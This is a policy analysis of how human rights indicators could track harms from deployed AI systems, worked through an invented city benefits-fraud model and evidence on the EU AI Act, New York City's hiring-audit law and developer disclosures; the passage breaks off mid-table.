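# Structural, process and outcome indicators for monitoring the societal effects of deployed AI systems

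## Deciding whose conduct and which harms to track

Human rights bodies use indicators, which are numbers or recorded facts that they can check again later, to judge how well a state respects people's rights. Structural indicators record commitments, such as whether a law exists and whom it covers. Process indicators record efforts to turn those commitments into results, such as the number of inspections a regulator carries out. Outcome indicators record what people experience, such as the share of people in need who receive a benefit. Regulators and researchers could use the same three kinds to track harm from AI systems in use.

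Before choosing indicators, anyone tracking harm from an AI system has to decide who is responsible for the result, which rights are at stake, and exactly what to monitor. A human rights treaty settles most of these questions for a state that has ratified it. But a deployed AI system usually involves several organisations under several laws, so the questions remain open.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A city benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year, one per person, and 95,000 of them are valid. The office buys a model from a software company, and staff use the model's scores to send 10,000 claims to investigators. Of those, 2,000 prove irregular and 8,000 valid, so the office wrongly investigates 8.4% of the 95,000 people with valid claims. The software company is the developer (it builds the model), the office is the deployer (it uses the model on people), and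 a national regulator oversees both. The setting is plausible, since Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, reports a British parliamentary committee's finding that public bodies already use AI to detect fraud in the benefits system.

The method in OHCHR's *Human Rights Indicators* (2012), a guide from the UN human rights office, is to split a right into a few attributes and then choose structural, process and outcome indicators for each one. It was made for judging states, and it leans on four conditions that OHCHR does not list in this form:

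- There is a known duty bearer, someone whom the law obliges to respect or secure the right.
- There is a settled legal standard to hold the number against.
- The thing under observation stays the same from one measurement to the next.
- At least some of the data comes from someone other than the party under scrutiny.

All of them wobble once a developer, a deployer and a regulator share the stage, though some wobble much more than others.

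### Who answers for a wrong investigation

In human rights law the duty bearer is primarily the state, and that answer fits the benefits office well. Under Principle 5 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a government that hands public services to a company keeps its human rights obligations and must be able to oversee the company, for example through independent monitoring. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, similarly concludes from Inter-American human rights law that a state is responsible for decisions that affect people's rights whether or not it used an AI tool to make them. So the city is responsible for all 8,000 wrong investigations, whoever wrote the software.

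A state is not automatically responsible for abuse by private firms, but it breaches its duty when it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress that abuse. Companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights, which the Guiding Principles describe as a standard of expected conduct, distinct from legal liability. What a company should do depends on how it is involved. If it causes a harm, it should stop. If it contributes to one, it should stop contributing and use whatever leverage it has over the others involved to reduce the remaining harm. If it does neither but its product is linked to the harm through a business relationship, the right response depends on its leverage, the severity of the abuse, how crucial the relationship is, and whether ending it would also hurt people.

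In the invented case, the city opens the investigations, so it causes the harm. The software company contributes if, for example, it trained the model on skewed records or shipped it with a default cut-off that flags too many people. If the company also licenses a language model from a third firm just to read scanned claim forms, that firm is probably only linked to the harm. Lawyers could dispute each of these classifications, especially where "contributing" ends.

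The scheme has trouble with leverage, which the Guiding Principles define as the ability to change the practices of whoever is doing the harm. A city that is one customer among hundreds may have very little leverage over its supplier. After an inquiry lasting more than a year, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made this its main complaint about liability. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. In its announcement of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee added that UK law applies mainly at the point of deployment, and that regulators have no power to test a system before its release.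 It wants every actor in the supply chain to have due diligence duties that depend on its role and the gravity of the risk. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government let its deadline for a reply pass without making any commitments.

In its legal statement on liability for AI, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce holds that English law can generally cope. As the law firm Freshfields summarises the reasoning, an AI system cannot itself be liable, so the question is always which people or companies are, and contract will usually decide that within a supply chain. Under the statement, as described in Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the parties are free to split the risk and limit their liability as they see fit. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026)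 accepts the doctrine but notes that, in practice, it can be hard to tell who controlled a given output when data providers, model developers, application developers, integrators and deployers are all involved.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the taskforce asked whether a court could work out who pays, while the committee asked whether the people able to prevent the harm have any reason to do so. A contract that puts every loss on the city makes it clear who pays but gives the company little reason to fix the model.

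Whoever chooses the indicators should split ownership of them among the parties rather than use the contract to identify the duty bearer, because the contract mostly reflects who had more bargaining power. The city owns the outcome indicator, the 8.4%, because it is the party with a duty to the claimants. Each party also gets process indicators for whatever it alone can change. The company's might be the share of model updates it tests before release, and the regulator's might be the number of inspections it carries out. If the regulator has no legal power to inspect, the legislature is at fault for the low number, and the missing power should be recorded as a structural indicator for the legislature.

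The city can also set requirements through procurement, but only before it signs a contract. EFF wants states to make publishing a system's documentation a condition of any contract, and Principle 6 of the Guiding Principles treats public purchasing as a chance to promote respect for rights.

Different obligations apply if we replace the city with a private bank that screens its customers for fraud. The bank has a responsibility to respect rights, and the state has a duty to protect people from the bank. A rate of 8.4% at the bank would not show that the state had broken any obligation without evidence of what the state had or had not done about it.

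### The standard, the unit and the data

The rights relevant to the benefits office are easy to name, and treaties cover them. But the treaties set no threshold that would make 8.4% acceptable or 5% a violation, and OHCHR leaves such thresholds to each national context. Its guide does distinguish obligations that bind immediately, such as the duty not to discriminate, from those a state may meet progressively if it lacks the resources. A tight budget therefore doesn't excuse the office for wrongly investigating one ethnic group at a higher rate than another, though it might, for a while, excuse taking too long to clear people.

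Under a test that EFF draws from Inter-American standards, a restriction on a right must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be adequate, necessary and proportionate to that aim. Finding irregular claims is plainly a legitimate aim, but whether four wrong investigations for each irregular claim are proportionate depends on what an investigation involves. A letter asking for a payslip is much less of a burden than three months without money, even though the 8.4% is the same in both cases. The test sets no numerical limit, so the office will have to defend whatever threshold it chooses.

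The standard for companies is even weaker. They are supposed to respect internationally recognised rights, but no general body of law turns this into duties for a model developer, and the parliamentary committee called the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused".

Monitoring also requires choosing a unit to track. Countries change too, but mostly slowly, and their laws carry dates, whereas a vendor can replace a model overnight. Suppose the company ships an update at the end of June and valid claims arrive evenly, 47,500 in each half of the year. The office wrongly investigates 3,000 valid claimants before the update and 5,000 after it, so the rate rises from 6.3% to 10.5%. The annual rate is still 8.4%, which is not the rate for either version. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in workshops held by the US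 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raised this problem of having to keep adapting to rapid releases from vendors.

The fix is mostly to define the unit being tracked as the office's practice of choosing claims to investigate, rather than the model. If the unit is the model, the series breaks at every release, and a city with bad numbers can start afresh by changing supplier. A series that tracks the practice continues through any change of software, or even a return to paper. The office would record the model version used for each claim, so that anyone can later calculate the rate for each version.

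The condition about independent data never strictly held for states, since governments produce much of the data on their own conduct. Human rights monitors rely on having other sources to compare with it. In the universal periodic review, for instance, UN member states examine one another's records using three reports. The government under review writes one, another collects UN information, and the third collects submissions from outside stakeholders, including civil society.

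The benefits office has no natural equivalent. The 8,000 figure comes from the city's investigators, who decide which claims were valid, while the company holds the scores and version history, so neither has all the information. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors use and reports back. Workshop participants spoke of "information asymmetry in monitoring", and one asked how anybody could trust internal compliance checks given how many compliance failures there are.

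Outside sources include rulings on appeals, surveys of claimants, and an auditor's review of a sample of closed files. Principle 20 of the Guiding Principles also calls on companies to track their response to harm using feedback from affected people as well as internal data. The likely obstacle is trade secrecy. Principle 21 protects "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality" when companies report on their impacts, whereas EFF argues that a company's material interests must not prevent people from understanding a decision about their rights, or the public from assessing whether a system works. The dispute is over which confidentiality requirements are legitimate. The outcome indicator, at least, requires no secret information, only the number of people investigated, the result of each case and the date. Of the four conditions, however, having an independent source is the hardest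 for the office to fix alone, because the source must be outside the office.

### Watching the system and watching its effects

Much of what goes by the name of AI monitoring looks at the system. The NIST publication by Rao and colleagues, numbered AI 800-4, is a useful map of that work and of where it stops. The team read an initial 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, with some help from three language models. They then held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium. The literature review grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The result is six categories of monitoring:

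- functionality, whether the system still works as intended
- operational, whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors, whether people get transparent and high-quality outputs
- security, whether the system resists attack and misuse
- compliance, whether it follows the relevant laws and directives
- large-scale impacts, whether it promotes "human flourishing"

Rao and colleagues limit their scope to an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. Their category for large-scale impacts seems slightly at odds with this scope, but they define it as covering properties of the system that have wide downstream effects, rather than the effects themselves.

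The invented office shows how different the two jobs can be. Judged as a system, the model looks decent. Of the claims it flags, 20% are irregular, against 5% of claims overall, so it finds irregular claims at four times the rate of a random draw. It sorts 89,000 of 100,000 claims correctly, which is 89% accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that flagged nobody would score 95%. None of these figures gives a claimant's chance of being wrongly investigated.

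Now suppose the office starts to suspend payments during investigations. The model and every functionality measure stay the same, but 8,000 people who did nothing wrong now go without money. Someone who monitors only the system, or only the 8.4%, will miss this.

Rao and colleagues identify three obstacles to tracking large-scale impacts. The field lacks agreed measures of benefit to people, and participants were still asking "how to define impact?" and how to notice that particular groups suffer more than others. Incident logs record harmful events one at a time, so they are poor at capturing harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case. The effects of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to follow because there may be no central organisation able to monitor them.

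This is good evidence of what practitioners found difficult in 2025, but it cannot show how common those difficulties are. The quotations come from notes, not recordings, and the organisers chose who came to the two smaller workshops. The literature review closed in June 2025, and the focus is on generative AI, which may well exclude fraud-scoring models.

The human rights method can help identify harms that incident logs miss. People don't usually report a fortnight of needless investigation to an incident database, so 8,000 such cases could occur without a single entry. An outcome indicator avoids this problem because it covers all 95,000 people exposed and records what happened to them.

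Finding that denominator takes extra work because investigators determine the validity of only the 10,000 claims they examine. The example stipulates that 3,000 irregular claims are undetected among the remaining 90,000. A real office would not know this number and would have to estimate it by checking a random sample of the claims its model did not select.

### Indicators for the benefits office

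OHCHR's table of indicators for the right to social security has four attributes: income security for workers, affordable health care, support for families and dependants, and targeted social assistance. These suit a country, but a city office runs only a small part of the last one. The outcome indicator for that attribute, the share of people in need who receive assistance, would also miss the harm in this case, because a valid claimant who is paid after four months under investigation counts as a success.

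The office therefore needs narrower attributes, as well as separate rows for non-discrimination and remedy, which OHCHR treats as norms that cut across every right. The parliamentary committee's concerns about AI relate largely to those two norms: people often do not know that AI plays a part in a decision about them, the harm falls hardest on groups that already face discrimination, and victims struggle to get redress. Where the law requires an impact assessment before use, the assessment is an obvious source of further attributes.

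| Right | Attribute | Structural indicator | Process indicator | Outcome indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security | Freedom from unfounded investigation | Whether city rules state the grounds for opening an investigation, and since when | Share of the model's referrals that an official checks against the file first | Share of valid claimants wrongly investigated (8.4%) |
| Social security | Payment during checks | Whether the law guarantees payment during an investigation, and for which benefits | Share of investigations that end within the time limit | Share of valid claimants who lose income during an investigation |
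| Non-discrimination | Equal treatment in selection | Whether equality law covers the automated selection of claims | Share of model versions that the developer tests for group differences before release | Gap between groups in the share of valid claimants wrongly investigated |
| Remedy | Knowledge of the model's role | Whether the office has a legal duty to tell claimants about the model | Share of investigated claimants who receive a notice | Share of investigated claimants who know that a model helped select them |
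| Remedy | Correction of mistakes | Whether an independent body can overturn the office's decisions | Share of complaints that get a decision within the time limit | Share of wrongly investigated claimants who recover what they lost |

The city, the national legislature and the developer are each responsible for different entries. The city cannot pass equality law or create a tribunal, so a poor entry on either counts against the national legislature. The developer is responsible for testing model versions, although the city can demand the results in its contract. The city is responsible for everything in the outcome column because it owes the duty to the claimants.

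Disagreement between process and outcome indicators is also informative. If officials check every referral the model makes but approve each in ten seconds, the process indicator is 100% while the outcome indicator stays at 8.4%. An office that reported only the process indicator would look exemplary. The committee had this kind of review in mind when it warned that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement.

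The table's outcome indicators also miss people who have stopped claiming, because they count only those who made a claim. Someone who was wrongly investigated last year may stop claiming because they cannot face another investigation. They then drop out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the rate might even improve. Finding such people would require a source outside the office's records, such as a household survey.

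### When nobody can list the uses in advance

The benefits office is close to the best case because it has one use, one group of affected people and a public body in charge. A general-purpose chatbot has none of this. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee note in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that frontier AI can serve many purposes, whereas conventional tools perform a specific task. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an expert note for EU-funded researchers, observes that as AI spreads into every activity, it may affect the rights that matter in each. Biased medical AI threatens health and non-discrimination, while a companion robot in a classroom raises questions about education, the rights of the child, and freedom of thought and religion. A single chatbot could plausibly be used in both settings.

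So the first step of the method, choosing a right to monitor and dividing it into attributes, has nothing definite to work on. The denominator is also missing. The benefits office can count its claims, but a chatbot company does not know how many of its users asked about benefits in order to decide whether to apply. Reading the conversations only partly solves this. Rao and colleagues cite the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing patterns of use, who acknowledge that they cannot definitively determine what users intend by a request or directly observe the full societal effects of a system's use. One workshop participant pointed out that the stakes depend on whether the user is a child, a doctor or someone in elder care, but this is often unknown. Responsibility is also less clear, because when people use the chatbot directly, its developer is also its deployer, and the state's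 role shrinks to the duty to protect.

Agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, make the problem harder. Yang (2026), in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*, reports an argument by Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Because uses range from booking a haircut to swarms of agents probing government systems, Wisniak thinks assessors have to work by specific use and sector, starting where the harm is most severe and the people most vulnerable. She singles out policing and immigration enforcement. Agents also change as they accumulate memory and gain access to new tools, so the unit being tracked is again unstable, this time with no version number to mark the change.

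Monitoring by sector can still find some of a chatbot's harms. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company with too many business partners to examine them all may start with the riskiest areas. A monitor can do the same by choosing a right and a group of people, then looking for the chatbot's effects on that group. For example, some residents of a city might ask a chatbot whether they qualify for a benefit, be wrongly told that they don't, and never apply. The benefits office would have no record of them, but a survey of eligible people who did not claim could find them if it asked where they got their advice. Whoever ran the survey would still have to show that the advice was why they didn't apply, which is hard. Even a very good survey would cover only one use of the chatbot in one city, and it could not show what fraction of the chatbot's total harm came from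 that use.

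## Measuring commitments and efforts: laws, audits and complaints

Most of the structural indicators proposed for the benefits office are yes-or-no questions, such as whether equality law covers the automated selection of claims or whether an independent body can overturn a decision. A yes can mean very little. Japan and the European Union would both get a yes for having a law on AI, but Japan's relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for private companies, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), while the EU's bans some practices and imposes binding duties on developers and deployers. The answer can also change, as it did in the United States in January 2025, when the new administration revoked an executive order directing federal work on AI safety.

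### What to record about a law

A useful indicator also gives the date from which a law's obligations apply, the systems it covers, its exemptions, and whether a regulator has the money and powers to enforce it. Recording only that the EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 would omit all of this, including the later dates from which its obligations apply.

Two duties in the EU AI Act matter most for tracking harm. Both concern "high-risk" systems, which are AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and AI for a list of sensitive uses (Annex III). Article 72 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to keep monitoring a high-risk system after it reaches the market, following a written plan. *Article 27* requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they start using it, then send the results to a market surveillance authority,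 the regulator that enforces the Act. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers in a few other listed uses. *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that deployers should decide in advance how they will respond if a risk materialises, for example through human oversight or procedures for complaints and redress.

The impact assessment was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The corresponding rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were both behind schedule.

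The start date for post-market monitoring is less clear. The duty to monitor is in Article 72, outside the three sections of the Act's Chapter III that the amendment postpones, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty most likely exists but has no systems to apply to until December 2027. The European Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. An indicator recording that post-market monitoring has been required since 2026 would therefore be defensible but misleading.

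The exemptions delay compliance further. Suppose the invented benefits office is in an EU country and began using its model, which counts as high-risk, in 2026. Because the model predates the postponed rules and a public authority uses it, the office has until 2 August 2030 to comply. At 8,000 wrong investigations a year, it could wrongly investigate about 21,000 people between December 2027 and that deadline. A private company with a high-risk system of the same age has no deadline unless the system's design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later if the developer put the first unit of that type on the market in time and has not changed the design since. The number of systems that stay outside the Act will therefore depend on how regulators interpret "significant", particularly for software that developers update every few weeks.

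Even where the assessment is compulsory, it applies to the first use of a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out that a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, and must update the information only when it considers that something has changed. The 2026 amendment also lets deployers copy in relevant parts of a data protection assessment, and requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire, including an automated tool, to simplify the work. These provisions are sensible for a small town hall, but they mean that a count of completed assessments will show little about how much thought went into them.

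The amended Act provides for the AI Office to have adequate resources "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding depends on each year's budget. The AI Office supervises only some systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority would probably be responsible for the benefits office's model, so the structural indicator should record that authority's budget and the number of staff it has working on AI.

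New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, is a good comparison because it has been in force longer. The dates below come from the *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, a guide to the law from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

| What to record | EU duty to assess impact on rights | New York City's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty starts | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses; 2 August 2030 for older systems that public authorities use | In effect from 1 January 2023, enforced from 5 July 2023 |
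| Who has the duty | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some other deployers | Employers and employment agencies, but not software vendors |
| Who decides whether a system is covered | The Act lists the uses, but a developer can judge that its own system poses no significant risk | The employer |
| Main exemption | Older private-sector systems with an unchanged design | Tools that do not outweigh the other factors in a decision |
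| Who receives the results | The market surveillance authority | Anyone who finds the summary on the employer's website |
| Enforcer | Mostly national authorities, some of them set up late | One city agency, which mainly responds to complaints |

Prabhakar and colleagues apply a similarly disciplined method to whole countries. They compare the EU with China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they score each government's full set of official instruments instead of its best-known law. Each score follows a fixed scale and cites the provision that justifies it. They record legal force separately because a detailed voluntary guide and a binding rule can address the same problem but create different duties. They also log where they searched, what evidence is missing and when they stopped looking, which helps readers distinguish a country with no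 rule from one whose rule the researchers failed to find. The scores describe policy on paper, and the researchers do not use them to estimate enforcement or results.

The Global Index on Responsible AI, a project led by the organisation Research ICT Africa, starts from human rights instead. *Designing a Rights-Based Global Index on Responsible AI* (2022) sets out a plan to turn UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted in 2021, into indicators and combine them with existing human rights obligations in a ranking of countries. Governments, companies and civil society would each have their own responsibilities, so the index would cover more than a country's laws. It would also judge poorer countries by what their resources allow, in line with the rule that states may realise some rights progressively.

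That adjustment is fair to governments, but a poor country could rank well for doing what it can while its citizens have nobody to appeal to. A ranking that adjusts for resources should also include the unadjusted answers.

### Whether a commitment predicts practice

Structural indicators are worth collecting partly because people assume that commitments lead to better treatment. But the plan for the Global Index acknowledges that enforcement is often ineffective where governments sign human rights treaties and never write them into national law. The gap between commitments and practice might be wider for AI, since much of its governance consists of voluntary principles.

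Comparing places that have a law with places that don't won't settle whether the law works, for at least two reasons. First, governments that already treat people well may find it easy to promise to do so, which makes the promise look more effective than it is. Second, a good law can make harm easier to see, which makes the law look less effective than it is. Suppose that the benefits office's investigators used to misjudge 1,000 valid claims as irregular, and nobody could appeal. The office would have recorded 7,000 wrong investigations among 94,000 apparently valid claims, or 7.4%. A new right of appeal then corrects all 1,000 mistakes, and the recorded rate rises to 8.4%, which was the true rate all along. Claimants are better off, but a researcher who compared the two years would conclude that the law had made things worse.

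One way around this problem is to follow a single commitment closely and see what people did about it. New York City's hiring law is probably the best-documented case for AI.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 applies to an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must then post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

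The main number in each audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it, although the employer might face trouble under federal discrimination law.

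The share of employers that publish an audit seems a good process indicator, because it measures an effort the law requires and anyone can check it online. Wright and colleagues tried to measure it in *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 267 of the employers had a job open in the city at the time, but the results among those were similar, with 14 reports and 12 notices.

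The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. If only the 18 that complied did, the rate was 100%. If 200 did, it was 9%, and if all of them did, it was 4.6%.

The uncertainty comes from how the city defined a covered tool. Under its rules, software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its own decision-making. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for finding nothing on a website. The employer may:

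- not use such a tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool
- still be looking for an auditor
- have commissioned an audit and withheld it
- send its notices by email
- have posted everything somewhere the students didn't look

They call the result "null compliance", a state of public knowledge in which missing paperwork is not evidence that anyone broke the law.

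The team also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One other employer reported that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law changed that employer's behaviour, but the count does not distinguish it from an employer that ignored the law.

The audits that employers published probably give too favourable a picture. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. An employer with a bad ratio has good reason not to publish it, because the penalty is at most $1,500 per violation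 per day, whereas a federal discrimination case could cost far more. Wright and colleagues caution that their data cannot prove that employers withheld audits for this reason.

Gerchick and colleagues continued the search until November 2024 and collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the record, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. The 44 reports can't be compared with the earlier 18 to show a trend, because the 44 came from an open-ended search and the 18 from a fixed sample. A comparison with the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, is more informative. The team found audits for about 2% of these companies, while over 98% use applicant-tracking software, according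 to an industry report. Such software often includes automated screening, but not always, so here too the number of companies that use automated screening is unknown.

They also found that many audits leave out applicants whose sex or race the employer never recorded, and that the results could often breach the four-fifths rule if those people were counted. Suppose the example above had 20 more applicants of unrecorded sex, and the software advanced none of them. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would fall from 40% to 33%, and their impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.67.

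A missing audit is easier to interpret when organisations must declare that a rule does not apply to them. In the EU, a developer that judges its own system to pose no significant risk, even though the system falls under a listed use, must record its reasons and enter the system in a public database. The 2026 amendment shortened the entry but kept the requirement. A developer that fails to notice its system is on the list would still be missing from the database, but regulators can check those that claim the exemption. If New York had required every employer above a certain size to declare each year either that it used a covered tool, and provide the audit, or that it did not, and explain why, the students could have compared their count with the number of employers that said they used such tools.

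### Checking the enforcer

The number of inspections a regulator carries out is also a process indicator, and New York offers a rare test of its reliability. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's audit of how the city enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. According to the Comptroller, the department had not used its own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

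An indicator reporting 32 companies reviewed would have been accurate, and one reporting a single compliance problem would have looked reassuring, but neither could have shown that the reviews were poor. Only a second team repeating the reviews could show that, and repeating even a small sample would probably be enough to catch a gap this large.

The choice of companies was another weakness. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of the consultancy DCI, that the department took the 32 names from lists, published by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had posted audits. Employers that had not posted an audit therefore could not be selected.

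The accounts disagree about whether the department could have done more to enforce the law. Wright and colleagues say the law relies on complaints and gives the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. Both may be right if the department is allowed to look for violations on its own initiative but cannot force a silent employer to hand over its files.

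The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true, but there could hardly be any such evidence under this law. The department also said that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. A structural indicator should record this, because a law is a weaker commitment than its text suggests if its enforcer only has the resources to wait for complaints. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it declined included finding out why so few people complain and setting up ways to look for violations beyond complaints.

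The city has a similar problem with its own software. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), a later state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson responded that the latest annual inventory listed a record number of tools. The record could mean that agencies are using more AI, reporting it more honestly, or both, and these call for different reactions. Checking a few agencies' contracts and invoices against the inventory would help show which explanation is right.

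### What developers publish about their models

Developers make an effort of their own when they test a model for social harm and publish the results. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how much of this they report. The team collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, together with 248 later sources, most of them studies and leaderboards by outsiders. It scored them on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Each topic received a score from 0 to 3:

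- 0 if the source reported no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The gap remained for all seven topics in a statistical model that accounted for differences between developers and countries.

The gap is real, but the two averages probably don't measure exactly the same thing. The team found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so any study it found was likely to score well on the topic searched for. It included developers' reports because a model had been released, and those reports scored zero on every topic they skipped. The comparison shows that outsiders who study a topic describe their work far more thoroughly than developers describe theirs. It is weaker evidence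 of how much outsiders cover, and they tend to concentrate on popular American and Chinese models.

The developers' scores fell on some topics. For environmental costs, the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25, while the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Averages over so few models can shift a lot depending on which companies release one that quarter, so Reuel and colleagues also followed individual companies. Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias in its OPT, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 models but made only vague mentions of it for its most recent release in the study. The industry-wide trend for bias is less clear, since the average dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and recovered to 1.09 in the third.

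The team's ten interviews with people at developers suggest that developers have stopped some testing and have also stopped publishing some results. One interviewee said that companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay", and that evaluations often happen only if they help the product or if regulation requires them. A falling score therefore shows that developers are disclosing less, but only someone with access to their internal work could determine whether they are also doing less.

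Outsiders can test a chatbot for stereotypes, but they must rely on its developer to disclose how much electricity its training used and what its data labellers earned. Only 15 of the 186 release reports covered data labour, and hardly any outside work did.

The scores are also limited as indicators of social harm. Reuel and colleagues rated whether a report described an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was any good, so a detailed account of a poor test could earn a 3. The study left out effects on people and society, such as inequality or loss of trust, because those depend on how the model is deployed. A regulator could reasonably use the scores to decide which developers to press for information, but they would be a poor guide to which model is harming more people.

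### Complaints answered and complaints never made

Public bodies like to measure how quickly they answer complaints, and OHCHR's method encourages this because complaint handling is a standard example of effort. In the hypothetical benefits office, 400 of the people it wrongly investigated complain. The office answers 360 of them within its 30-day limit and reports a score of 90%.

Of the 8,000 people the office wrongly investigated, 7,600 never complained. The office gave a timely answer to 360 of the 400 who did, or 90%, but those 360 are only 4.5% of everyone who had grounds to complain. The 90% rate describes how the complaints desk performs, while the 4.5% rate comes closer to describing what happens to people when the office makes a mistake.

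The 90% score can also fall when more people learn how to complain. Suppose the office starts enclosing a clear leaflet about complaints with every letter, and complaints double to 800. If the same staff still answer 360 on time, the score falls to 45%. As many people get a timely answer as before, and 400 more have voiced a complaint, but a manager who watched only the score would be inclined to withdraw the leaflet.

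People may not complain for many reasons. Some will have shrugged off a brief investigation, while others did not know they could complain, thought it pointless, or were afraid of drawing attention to their claim. Complaints can also get lost before they reach the regulator. In New York, the Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Because those calls never arrived, the department's figures could have shown every complaint answered within a day.

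Test calls are a cheap way to measure this part of the process, and the benefits office could use them too. Alongside the 90%, it would need three more numbers: the share of test complaints that reach the right desk, the share of wrongly investigated people who know they can complain (which takes a short survey), and the share who do complain, currently 5%. A low complaint rate is hard to interpret alone, but if most people know about the procedure and test complaints get through, it is more plausible that those who didn't complain thought it wasn't worth the trouble.

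### When to keep a process indicator

OHCHR's scheme includes process indicators because they link commitments to outcomes. This suggests keeping one only if there is evidence that the outcome changes when the indicator does. The evidence should come from the setting where the indicator is used, since a check that works in one office may be a formality in another.

The benefits office can run the test on the most popular safeguard, having an official check each of the model's referrals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model flags another 10,000 claims the following year, 8,000 of them again valid, and the office splits them at random into two halves. In the first half, an official glances at each file and approves the referral, as before. In the second half, the official must phone the claimant about anything that looks odd before an investigation can begin.

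| | File check only | File check and phone call |
|---|---|---|
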